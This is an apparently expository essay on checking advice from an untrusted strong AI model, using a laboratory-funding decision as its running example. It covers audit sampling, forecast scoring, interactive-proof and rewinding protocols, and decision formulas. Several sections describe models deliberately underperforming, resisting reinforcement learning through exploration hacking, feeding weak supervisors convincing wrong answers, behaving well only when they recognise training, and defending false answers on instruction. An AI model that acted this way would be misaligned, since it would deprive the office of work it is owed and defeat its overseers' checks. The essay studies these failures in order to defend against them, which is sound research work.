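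Checking five of the twenty figures catches an average of 0.75 false figures out of three, so an expert who catches one has probably missed others. The office should then check all twenty or discard them all. It should draw the sample only after the model has given every answer, since a model with access to the sample could produce accurate answers for those figures alone. It makes sense to audit answers more often if they could change the decision, provided that every answer has some chance of selection.

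### Scoring against later events

None of these checks tests the probability itself, and a single outcome can refute a probability only if the forecast was 0 or 1. Suppose the model estimates a 0.7 chance that the office will find enough staff. If the office finds them, that outcome is consistent with 0.7, but also with 0.5 and 0.95. If it doesn't, the model's estimate had already given that outcome a 0.3 chance.

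Many outcomes together are more informative than one. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On events with a 0.7 chance of happening, a forecaster who always answers 0.7 averages 0.21, and one who always answers 0.5 averages 0.25. Chance can easily obscure a gap this small, and it takes about 84 independent forecasts for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

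The office won't build 84 laboratories, but it could score the model on other forecasts that resolve within weeks. That record is relevant only if the model forecasts the laboratory as honestly as it makes those other forecasts. A model that can identify the laboratory forecast as the important one may be less honest about it.

Before any of the events happen, the office can also test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If the law has a 0.8 chance of passing, and the chance of finding staff once it has passed is 0.7, the chance of both is 0.56. If a model gives 0.45 for both, at least one of its estimates is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such inconsistencies by how much a bettor could gain from them whatever the outcome. But 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 are also consistent, so a model that lowers all its estimates consistently will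 pass the test.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

The audit above relied on an expert who never errs. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses what happens when the expert can make mistakes. It starts from the interactive proof, a concept in computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In the paper's version, the prover is a language model with unlimited computing power, and the verifier is a person with time for a limited number of rounds. In each round the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough passes.

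Three numbers describe a round:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person makes no mistake.
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. Its chance of passing one round is then at most 1 − c(1 − q), and its chance of passing n rounds is at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ. A true claim from an honest model passes all n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

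Adding checks (increasing n) gives more protection against false claims, but it also raises the risk of rejecting a true one, as adding steps to an argument does. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time (q = 0.5), the person is right 95 per cent of the time, and an honest model always answers adequately. One check lets through up to 52.5 per cent of false claims and at least 95 per cent of true ones. These bounds fall to 4 and 77 per cent with five checks, and to 0.2 and 60 per cent with ten.

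Under these formulas, no number of checks guarantees that the office will accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. The office needs at least five checks to meet the first target, but can use at most two to meet the second. If the person is right 99 per cent of the time, any number from five to ten meets both targets. Making each check easier to perform may therefore help more than adding checks.

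Several small checks can beat one large check when the large one is so hard that people often get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues use the example of checking a claimed product of two 20-by-20 matrices. A person could multiply the matrices and compare every entry, which would expose any error if done correctly. Or they could multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results match, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. For the same total effort, five of these small checks let through at most 3.3 per cent of false claims and still pass at least 91 per cent of true ones, while the full multiplication lets through up to 6.2 per cent of false claims because the person makes a mistake that often.

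That comparison depends on how tiring Zhang and colleagues assumed each task to be. When they halved the assumed burden of the full multiplication, it passed at most 3.4 per cent of false claims and at least 96.6 per cent of true ones, so one large check was the better choice.

Small checks also need a good chance of finding the error. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, perhaps only one of which fails. An organiser who checks one random requirement at a time, and is right 90 per cent of the time, needs 332 passed checks to hold false acceptances to 5 per cent. If the organiser checks a random requirement in only one round in five and follows up suspicions from the conversation in the rest, the number rises to 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. In the laboratory example, it would be better to verify every declared vote than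 to keep sampling them.

An office that distrusts its model will find c the hardest of the three numbers to establish. An average success rate from staff training isn't enough, because c has to hold for any answer the model gives, including an accurate one presented in a way that makes mistakes more likely. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

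Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model defended an answer while a second accepted, rejected or challenged it. On GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, 93.5 per cent of the answers that Haiku accepted without revision were correct, compared with 51.1 per cent of the rest. They then told Sonnet the correct answers and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep its defence convincing. These low acceptance rates are encouraging, but Haiku had also declined to accept a third of Sonnet's correct first answers in the ordinary runs, so some of its resistance may have been a general reluctance to accept answers.

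The same pair did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Haiku accepted unchanged 32 per cent of Sonnet's false first answers but only 25 per cent of the true ones. In a stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 defending and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, the checker accepted 37 per cent of false first answers and 73 per cent of true ones.

These simulations provide no estimate of c because no people took part in them. They also provide no estimate of q, because the verifying model chose its own challenges instead of running checks with a known chance of exposing an error. The two deceptive instructions cover only a small part of what a capable model might try.

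### Work that depends on many human judgments

Some subanswers depend on thousands of small judgments. To gauge support for the law, for example, the model might read 10,000 public comments and classify each as for or against. A person could judge any one comment but could not read them all. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for such work. It treats human judgment as an oracle, a source that gives a fixed answer to each question but whose workings nobody can inspect. In this protocol the person's judgment is correct by definition, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who judges wrongly.

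The protocol follows *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which showed that a weak verifier can check such work from a single untrusted model, without the truthful opponent that debate requires. No efficient method can do this for every computation that consults an oracle. Guan and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong.

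The model first commits to all its judgments and to a record of the calculation from them to the result. The verifier tests a few points in that record to check that the result follows from the judgments. It then picks some judgments at random and compares them with a person's answers to the same questions. If the result is false, more than a share ε of the judgments must be wrong, so a sample of roughly 1/ε has a good chance of including a wrong one. With ε = 0.1, a sample of 29 catches a wrong judgment with probability 0.95, however many judgments the model made.

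A dishonest model could defeat the sampling by adjusting its answers to fit the questions it had already received. To prevent this, the verifier saves the model's state once the judgments are fixed and rewinds the model to that state before each question, so it answers each one without knowing about the others. Cryptography can also bind a prover to its answers, but in a test on an ordinary computation, the prover ran about twice as fast with rewinding.

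Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier in place of human judgment. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million guesses. The verifier needed a median of only about 76 guesses, and this number hardly changed with the size of the vote. However, Guan and colleagues had chosen 50 images for which the vote was robust. They point out that someone could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling guesses directly, so the experiment is better evidence of how few guesses the verifier needs than of whether the protocol is necessary.

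The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes anywhere that the verifier does not rewind, such as in a file or on a website. It also doesn't cover the laboratory decision as a whole, because that decision isn't robust. Lowering the staffing estimate from 0.7 to 0.6 is enough to reverse it. The office can still use the technique after the model has reported its twenty delivery times, by asking about each order separately and starting each time from the same saved conversation. The model then cannot fit its account of one order to what it has already claimed about another.

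### What can be checked and what matters

In the laboratory example, the most valuable answers are harder to check. The office can compute an average delay exactly, but certainty about the equipment would help it less than certainty about staffing, which depends on how many engineers will want the jobs next year. Other strategic questions are even harder to check. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees exclude preferences, contested judgments, and claims for which no evidence is available. No check described here covers how much the office should value being the first to have such a laboratory.

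The office can ask about past recruitment at comparable laboratories instead, but there may be too few of them. With records from twenty laboratories, an estimated share of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.1, which is more than its distance from the break-even point of 0.625.

The office can sometimes gather better evidence itself. For example, it could advertise a few of the engineering posts before it commits the 40 million and see who applies. This would delay the project, and early applicants may not be typical, but the result would not depend on the model's honesty. Where no such test exists, the office has to rely on its own estimate or give weight to an answer it cannot check. If it follows the scheme strictly, it uses the strong model's help with delivery records and past votes but estimates staffing itself.

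## Whether checking stops a model from holding back

A check lets the office discard a false subanswer, but it does not supply a better one. Suppose the office asks how quickly comparable public laboratories filled their engineering vacancies, and the model returns accurate records for three laboratories when it could have found twelve. All three records pass, and the office gets a much rougher estimate than the model could have given it. The office therefore needs some reason to expect the model's best work, as well as a way to catch its errors.

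### Carlsmith's hypothesis

The main reason on offer is Carlsmith's "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. It holds that if a model is capable of a task, and people can check whether it has done the task, then with rare exceptions they can get the model to do it using existing training methods. Carlsmith restricts the claim to models that are not wildly superhuman. The argument for it has three premises:

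1. People can score the model's performance, because they can check it.
2. Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely.
3. The model already has the ability, so training only has to bring it out, which is easier than teaching it.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. Only someone who has hacked a certain computer can make a blue banana appear on its screen. The owner doesn't know how to hack it but can easily see whether the banana is there. If a model could hack the computer but strongly preferred not to, the hypothesis implies that the owner could probably train it to do so. One might object that spies have worked for years inside weapons projects without changing sides. Shulman replies that nobody adjusted a spy's brain each time he happened to help the project, whereas training does something like this to a model.

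The "rare exceptions" matter because, if nobody can identify them in advance, a model that fails a checkable task may still be holding back. Successes are more useful than failures because an office with twelve verified recruitment records can use them whatever the model's motives were.

The first premise is weaker for advice than for hacking. In the hacking case, the banana either appears or doesn't, but a subanswer can be correct and still be much worse than the model's best. If the score is only pass or fail, a list of three accurate laboratory records scores the same as a list of twelve, so training doesn't favour the longer list. The score has to rise with quality, for instance by counting the relevant laboratories found or by using the Brier score for forecasts. Even then, the scorer may not know whether a list of twelve laboratories is complete or leaves out most of them.

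The third premise depends on what "ability" means. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that researchers often call a model capable of a task if a little training gets it to do the task, which would make the hypothesis true by definition. Another reader proposed that a model has an ability if training on at most 1,000 good examples would bring it out, even if nobody has those examples. People would count as able to get the model to use the ability if they succeeded with a large budget, perhaps 1 per cent of the cost of its original training. Under these definitions, the hypothesis could be false. But nobody could spend that much on each of a thousand abilities, so the same reader hoped that training against sandbagging on about ten of them would remove it from the rest.

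### Exploration hacking

The second premise has the most serious problem. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the scores.

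Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a good answer. The chance that n attempts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a good answer on each attempt, it will almost certainly give one in 10,000 attempts, but if the chance is one in a million, it has only a 1 per cent chance of doing so. A model that can make its good answers rare enough can therefore prevent training from drawing out an ability. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in its title as a model strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. A reader of Carlsmith's essay compared exploration hacking to avoiding nicotine addiction by never smoking.

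Another reader offered a counterexample to the hypothesis. In it, a model has a secret slogan that would make its copies start a coordinated rebellion if they read it. Producing the slogan is a checkable task, because people could show the model's output to another copy and watch what that copy does. But the model can choose never to produce the slogan, and then training never gets a chance to reward the model for producing it. The reader had no idea whether such a slogan was realistic, and was unsure whether to call this sandbagging or just a very hard search that the model declines to help with.

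The usual remedy for holding back is to show the model good answers and train it to imitate them, which works even if the model would never have produced them. Carlsmith therefore separates tasks that people can perform from the larger set that they can only check. He also suggests that a model may not know which tasks people can perform. If it holds back on one of those, people can train the behaviour out and perhaps change its motives, so it may decide that holding back is too risky. This deterrent would depend on the model's uncertainty, and a model that knew more about its supervisors might take the risk.

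### When holding back survives training

Redwood Research's analysis of sandbagging lists two properties that make exploration hacking easy. One is that the model already knows which actions would earn a high reward. The other is that those actions are very different from the ones it takes, so it won't stumble on them through the randomness in its output. The secret slogan has both properties, as does a software flaw that the model learned about early in its training and never mentions.

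A model that doesn't know the best answer can't reliably avoid giving it. For this reason, Redwood Research is not very worried about models refusing to learn new skills, but is pessimistic about getting them to reveal secrets. Training can also move a model gradually from bad answers to good ones if the two are close together.

By these criteria, the office should find it easier to get a model's full effort on numerical forecasts than on ideas. A model that says 0.6 when it believes 0.7 will sometimes say 0.65 by chance, and over many scored forecasts training would favour the better numbers. The suggestion to rent an existing laboratory is much easier to withhold, because the model either makes it or doesn't, and there are no intermediate answers for training to reward.

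Redwood Research argues that training a model to imitate examples from outside the model brings it up to the quality of the examples or to the limit of what it can imitate, whichever is lower. If a model still plays chess worse than a grandmaster after training on a grandmaster's moves, it probably never had the ability to play that well. A model that does reach grandmaster level might still be hiding the ability to play better. Human examples can also miss methods that suit only an AI.

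The office wanted the strong model because it can do better work than the staff. But if the staff write the examples, the guarantee covers only work as good as their own. To get better work, the office has to reward the model's own attempts, which makes exploration hacking possible.

Experiments support both parts of this account. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance through further training, without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of it, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. Examples from a weaker model raised performance above that model's level,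 but usually not to the full level. Reinforcement learning without examples often worked too, unless the locked model was so poor at the task that it produced almost no correct answers to reward.

Those models were imitating weakness and had no strategy for resisting training. Jang and colleagues trained models to resist it, and some kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning, although training them to imitate good examples quickly restored their performance. This shows that models can resist training, but not that they would do so without being specially trained to.

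### Training with a weak supervisor

Someone who distrusts a strong model may have only weaker models to grade it. A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, tested whether training can remove sandbagging in this situation. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models…* describes the study's design and main results.

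One team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers when its standing instructions told it to, which it did in up to 90 per cent of cases. A second team tried to recover the model's real performance on Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems. It had ten verified answers and a weaker model as a supervisor, either GPT-4o mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The first team knew the second team's methods and could prepare for them.

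| Training | Source of answers or scores | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | GPT-4o mini | 85–94% |
| Imitation | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% on mathematics |
| Imitation | Ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement | Weaker supervisor | Almost none on mathematics |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | Weaker supervisor, including Llama | 88–99% |
| The same, but the model can recognise training | Llama 3.1 8B | 36% on mathematics, 60% on science |

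Reinforcement learning failed for different reasons depending on how the answers were scored. When a weak supervisor scored them, the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor found convincing, so its reward rose but its accuracy didn't. Scoring with the ten verified answers was reliable, but the model never tried a correct answer that could be rewarded. Training the model to imitate a supervisor, even a poor one, broke its habit of answering wrongly. It then began to try correct answers, which reinforcement learning could reward.

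The combined result is encouraging for the scheme because the model ended up performing far better than its supervisor, and the supervisors were in roughly the same position as the office's trusted model.

The last row is the main reason for caution. When the model had clues about whether it was in training or in use, it could answer correctly in training and return to wrong answers afterwards. In some runs, reinforcement learning undid part of the improvement from imitation. The method therefore requires that the model cannot tell training from use. The Decoder notes that recent models have become better at recognising tests. A real decision about a 40 million laboratory, with its own documents and deadlines, may be easy to distinguish from a training exercise.

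The study has other limits. The first team had used narrow training to instill the sandbagging, which may produce a shallower habit than one a model develops by itself. The tasks were also short and had right answers, whereas work with many steps would give a model more opportunities for subtle sabotage, such as reading the wrong data file.

An office that rents its model from a developer may also be unable to train it. Its checks filter the answers without changing the model, so it depends on whatever training the developer did. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests training several different models on the best answer that any of them finds. The office could adapt this idea without training by putting the recruitment question to models from different developers and keeping every record that passes the check. If one model returns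 three laboratories and another returns nine, the office knows that the first list was incomplete, but not whether the model left laboratories out on purpose.

### Whether effort carries over to unscored questions

Suppose the developer has trained the model on many scored questions, and the model now does its best on them. The office would still want help with questions nobody can score in time, such as how many engineers will want the jobs next year. It would also want the model to mention things nobody asked about.

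Redwood Research distinguishes two ways training might change a sandbagging model. Training might change the model's general decision about whether to hold back, in which case the model would try harder everywhere. Or it might change only the decision about a particular type of question, in which case the model would learn to try harder on the trained questions and still hold back on others.

The general kind of change could reinforce itself. According to Redwood Research's notes, training on a few good answers the model had been avoiding might make it hold back a little less. It would then try more good answers, training would reward those too, and so on. To prevent this, the model would have to keep a stable boundary between what it will and won't try, which might be difficult. There is little evidence for such a cascade. Reinforcement learning worked on the password-locked models at a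 reasonable pace, but more slowly than a cascade would suggest.

In those experiments, examples from one subject restored performance in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. However, the model had been holding back on all of these subjects. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on a subject they had never locked, its performance on the locked ones recovered little. The office may well be in this position. If the model has always been honest about delivery records, training it on those records would not correct anything.

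The sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues built show the same contrast. One held back on many tasks. After training on a single worked answer to a science question, it improved by 17 per cent on a set of computer security exercises and by 41 per cent on noughts and crosses. Another held back only on the security exercises, and training it on other tasks did not improve its performance on them. A single example from those exercises would have raised its accuracy by about 35 points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there was only one model of each kind. But a model with an interest in the laboratory decision would have reason to behave like the selective one and work honestly on any task where someone checks its answers.

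*An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* tested this kind of transfer. The experimenters told a model to fail Olympiad mathematics problems and do everything else properly, then trained it on other material, such as a weaker model's solutions to programming problems, to see whether its mathematics would recover. It did when the instruction to fail was also present during training. When the instruction appeared only in the final test, which is closer to the case of a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons, ordinary training on programming did not restore its mathematics.

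Two other methods succeeded in that harder case, but not in a useful way. One trained the model on correct programs paired with requests to write faulty ones, which might have taught it to refuse to sandbag. The other, meant as a control, used requests to write comments in the style of a pirate instead. Both worked because they made the model worse at following its standing instructions in general, including the instruction to fail. That would not help with a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because it isn't following such an instruction.

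A model that gives full effort on forecasts that resolve within weeks may still hold back on long-range ones, because it can infer from the date in the question that nobody will know the answer before the office decides.

Volunteered considerations are even harder to check, because silence looks the same whether the model is holding back or has nothing to add. Redwood Research suggests a partial remedy for models that criticise other work: train them hard on flaws that people have planted or already know about. The office's developer could do the same with old projects, removing a known problem from the file and rewarding the model if it raises the problem unprompted. This training might not get the model to volunteer a consideration that it is confident no human would have found. It could still help if the model sometimes misjudges what people know, because training could then correct it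 for withholding a problem they knew about.

### What would show that effort carries over

A convincing experiment would start with a model that holds back only on questions like the office's unscored ones, and whose full ability the experimenters know. They would train it on scored questions alone, then measure how much of its hidden performance came back on the others. For forecasts, they could calculate

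share recovered = (B₀ − B₁) / (B₀ − B*),

where B₀ is the Brier score before training, B₁ the score afterwards and B* the score at full effort. A model that goes from 0.24 to 0.18, and could reach 0.16, has recovered 75 per cent. For volunteered considerations, they could do the same calculation with the share of planted problems that the model fails to mention.

To avoid waiting years for forecasts to resolve, the experimenters could ask an older model without internet access about events that happened after its training data ended. They could then score its answers immediately against the known outcomes. The questions should look like ones that nobody will ever score, because a model may hold back less if it detects a test.

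The experiment needs at least two comparisons. One is an honest model given the same training, because Taylor and colleagues found that training on one task sometimes improved an honest model on another, and that ordinary learning should not count as recovered effort. The other is a control like the pirate comments, to show that the training reduced sandbagging and not just obedience to instructions. If the selective model still recovered most of its hidden performance across several subjects and several ways of creating the sandbagging, the office would have some reason to trust the model's effort on questions the office cannot score.

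Building a suitable model is difficult. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* describes attempts to make models sandbag through training instead of instructions, but the resulting models tended to stop sandbagging after weak, unrelated training such as imitating pirate talk. When sandbagging disappears that easily, its disappearance is weak evidence about how a model with a reason to sandbag would behave.

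The office can also run a smaller test that needs no training. Redwood Research's notes suggest changing information that should not affect the answer and seeing whether performance changes. The office could ask for the same recruitment forecast in two separate conversations, once for an AI testing laboratory and once for a chemistry laboratory hiring the same kinds of engineer at the same pay. A large and repeated gap between the forecasts would be a warning, although engineers may prefer one employer to the other. A model that holds back equally in both versions would show no gap.

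## Combining subanswers by a fixed rule

If the three estimates about the laboratory pass their checks, the office still has to turn them into a recommendation. It can use a fixed rule, a formula it chooses before the subanswers arrive. Choosing early matters because someone who has seen the numbers can pick the formula that gives the answer they want. A fixed rule also makes the recommendation easy to question, since anyone can change one number and rerun the calculation.

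### Expected utility

The expected utility rule needs a list of options, a list of states the world might turn out to be in, a probability for each state, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much the decision maker values it. The value of an option a is

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states s. The rule recommends the option with the highest value.

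Three conditions that can each hold or fail make eight possible states. In seven of them the office loses its 40 million, and in the eighth, where all three conditions hold, it gains 60 million (100 − 40). If the conditions are independent, that eighth state has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448, so

EU(build) = 0.448 × 60 + 0.552 × (−40) = 26.88 − 22.08 = 4.8 million.

This matches the earlier calculation and is more than the zero from not building, so building is the better choice under the rule. The 0.448 figure is wrong if the conditions affect one another.

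The calculation also gives a million lost the same weight as a million gained. The office may want to give losses more weight, for instance because the legislature would lose confidence in it if a laboratory failed. If it gives losses more than about 1.22 times the weight of gains (26.88 / 22.08), the recommendation reverses. The strong model cannot determine the right weight, because that depends on what the office cares about.

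### Bayesian updating

A probability such as 0.7 for staffing often has to change as evidence comes in. Bayesian updating does this with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false:

LR = P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false).

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The rule works with odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

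new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Suppose the office starts with a 0.7 probability of finding enough staff, which is odds of 2.33. It advertises a few posts, and fewer than ten people apply. Records show that this happened to 30 per cent of the similar laboratories that later found enough staff and 60 per cent of those that didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, so the odds fall to 1.17 and the probability to 0.54. Building would now lose 5.5 million on average. The office then receives a salary survey whose results are 1.5 times as likely if it will find enough staff as if it won't. The odds rise to 1.75 and the probability to 0.64, and building would now gain 0.7 million on average.

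The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If two newspapers report the same salary survey, for example, multiplying would count the survey twice.

Likelihood ratios suit the scheme because the trusted side can check some of them. For example, it can count how many laboratories with few early applicants went on to fill their posts, even though it can't look up the probability that this office will find enough staff. With only twenty laboratories on record, the counts would be rough.

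### Weighted sums

The third rule gives each option a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x is a rating on one factor and each w is that factor's weight. In an equal-weight sum, every w is the same. If the factors have different units, the office first has to standardise them by subtracting each factor's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a price in thousands would affect the sum far more than a quality rating out of ten.

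A weighted sum works well for ranking similar options, such as ten equipment suppliers that differ in price, quality and delivery record. It is a poor rule for deciding whether to build a laboratory, because a high value on one condition can make up for a low value on another. If the equipment and the law are certain but the office can hire nobody, the three probabilities add up to 2, the same total as when each probability is two thirds. Yet the laboratory would be useless in the first case and have a 30 per cent chance of success in the second.

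### Formulas compared with human judgment

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since at least the 1940s, mostly on predictions about people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies in which the formulas and the experts used the same information. It focuses mainly on "improper" models, which are weighted sums whose weights are not fitted to past outcomes.

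In one of his examples, an admissions committee rated applicants to the graduate psychology program at the University of Oregon, and several years later the faculty rated how well the students had done. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equal-weight sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings. The 0.19 figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

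In all five such comparisons, equal weights beat the average judge. The closest case was telling neurotic from psychotic patients, where equal weights had a correlation of 0.34 and the average judge 0.28. Even random weights matched or beat the average judge, as long as each factor counted in the right direction, because changing the weights changes the ranking fairly little. For example, if X and Y are unrelated factors with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8.

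Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to look at and bad at combining it. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors rated features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' ratings of the features did.

Later reviews agree that formulas are more accurate than human judgement, but differ on by how much. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

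*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
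| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The judges always had at least the information that went into the formula, often had more, and also knew the jobs and organisations in question. However, weights fitted to one group of people usually predict less well in another, and when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Some of the averages also come from few people, such as the 0.46 for judgment in the last row, which comes from 161 students.

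This research supports using a simple formula even when there is too little data to fit one. According to Dawes, fitted weights need about 15 to 20 past cases per factor before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. An office using three factors would therefore need about 45 to 60 past cases, far more than the twenty it would have from records of twenty laboratories.

But most of these results measure how well a method ranks people. Dawes defended this by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best from a set. The office, however, has to decide whether a single laboratory project is worth a fixed cost, and a rule that ranks laboratories perfectly could still overvalue every one of them by 10 million. The office needs probabilities of about the right size, which these studies did not test.

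### DeLLMa

In more recent systems, a language model supplies the numbers and a formula combines them. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example based on expected utility, and it ran mainly on GPT-4. In one set of test problems, a farmer must choose which of several fruits to plant. The model receives a government report on the fruit market and recent price and yield figures. The system then works in four steps.

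1. The model lists factors that could affect the farmer's revenue and a few plausible values for each. With k factors and l values per factor, there are lᵏ possible states.
2. The model labels each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A fixed table converts the labels into numbers, and the program multiplies the numbers across factors to get the probability of a whole state.
3. The program draws a sample of states and pairs each one with every fruit. The model ranks these pairs in batches, according to how well each would meet the farmer's goal. The program then converts the rankings into utilities with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each pair a score u so that pair i ranks above pair j with probability exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)).
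4. The program averages the utilities of each fruit over the sampled states and picks the highest. The language model plays no part in this step.

The multiplication in step 2 assumes that the factors are independent. Liu and colleagues assumed this to keep the computation simple. The assumption is doubtful even for fruit, since a poor harvest tends to raise prices.

At its best, DeLLMa picked the most profitable fruit in 73.3 per cent of 120 problems, and the stock that would gain most in December 2023 in 64.2 per cent of another 120. When asked directly, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model of the time, scored 33.3 per cent on the fruit problems and 35.0 per cent on the stock problems, little better than the roughly 30 per cent expected from random guessing.

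Both models are now far out of date, and the tests were narrower than they look. The 120 farming problems are all possible selections from the same seven fruits in the same year, and the stock problems use seven stocks in the same month. Someone who knew only which fruit was best would get at least 63 of the 120 farming problems right. The results therefore depend on two rankings of seven items, and a lucky guess about one item affects dozens of problems.

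In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the model's probabilities with equal ones and reran the farming problems with a smaller sample of states. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60.0 to 58.3 per cent, a difference of two problems. They took this as a sign that the method tolerates poor forecasts. It also means that most of GPT-4's improvement came from something other than the forecasts, probably from making the model compare specific outcomes. The laboratory decision is much more sensitive to forecast errors, since a small change in the staffing estimate can reverse it.

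### LEAP

DeLLMa's model reads all the background material at once. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the model read one piece of evidence at a time and combines the results by Bayesian updating. The system starts after a search has collected the evidence, and it answers questions that have either a fixed set of options or a numerical answer.

It first needs a prior, meaning a probability for each option before any evidence. Where there is a reliable history, such as past prices, the program calculates the prior from it. Otherwise, the model estimates one without seeing the evidence, or the program uses a deliberately cautious default. The model then receives the question with a single piece of evidence and reports how strongly that evidence supports or opposes each option. It does not see the other evidence or give a forecast. A fixed table converts its reports into likelihoods.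 On questions where several options can be true, for example, strong support for an option becomes 0.85 if the option is true and 0.15 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. Leaving out some adjustable weights, the program then calculates

log P(k | all evidence) = log P₀(k) + log L₁(k) + … + log Lₙ(k) + constant,

where P₀(k) is the prior for option k, Lᵢ(k) is the likelihood of the i-th piece of evidence if k is true, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

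The system also has some safeguards. It keeps only one item from each group that shares a source. It asks about each item up to ten times and gives the item less influence if the answers disagree. For numerical questions with a prior from past data, it discards any estimate more than four standard deviations from the prior average.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of the highest price Apple's shares would reach on 23 January 2026. The previous seven daily highs gave a prior centred on 250.74 dollars. The model had mistaken an analyst's target price of 190 dollars for an estimate of the next day's price. The program discarded that figure and arrived at 250.16. The true figure was 249.41. The same model had made a closer forecast, 249.0, when it read everything at once. LEAP's advantage here was that a reader could see the model's mistake and that the program had discarded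 the figure.

The main comparison covered 347 questions and gave both methods the same evidence. In the direct method, the model read all the evidence in one prompt and wrote a forecast. For questions with fixed options, the table shows the share each method got right and its Brier score (averaged over the options).

| Model | Correct, direct | Correct, LEAP | Brier, direct | Brier, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
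| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

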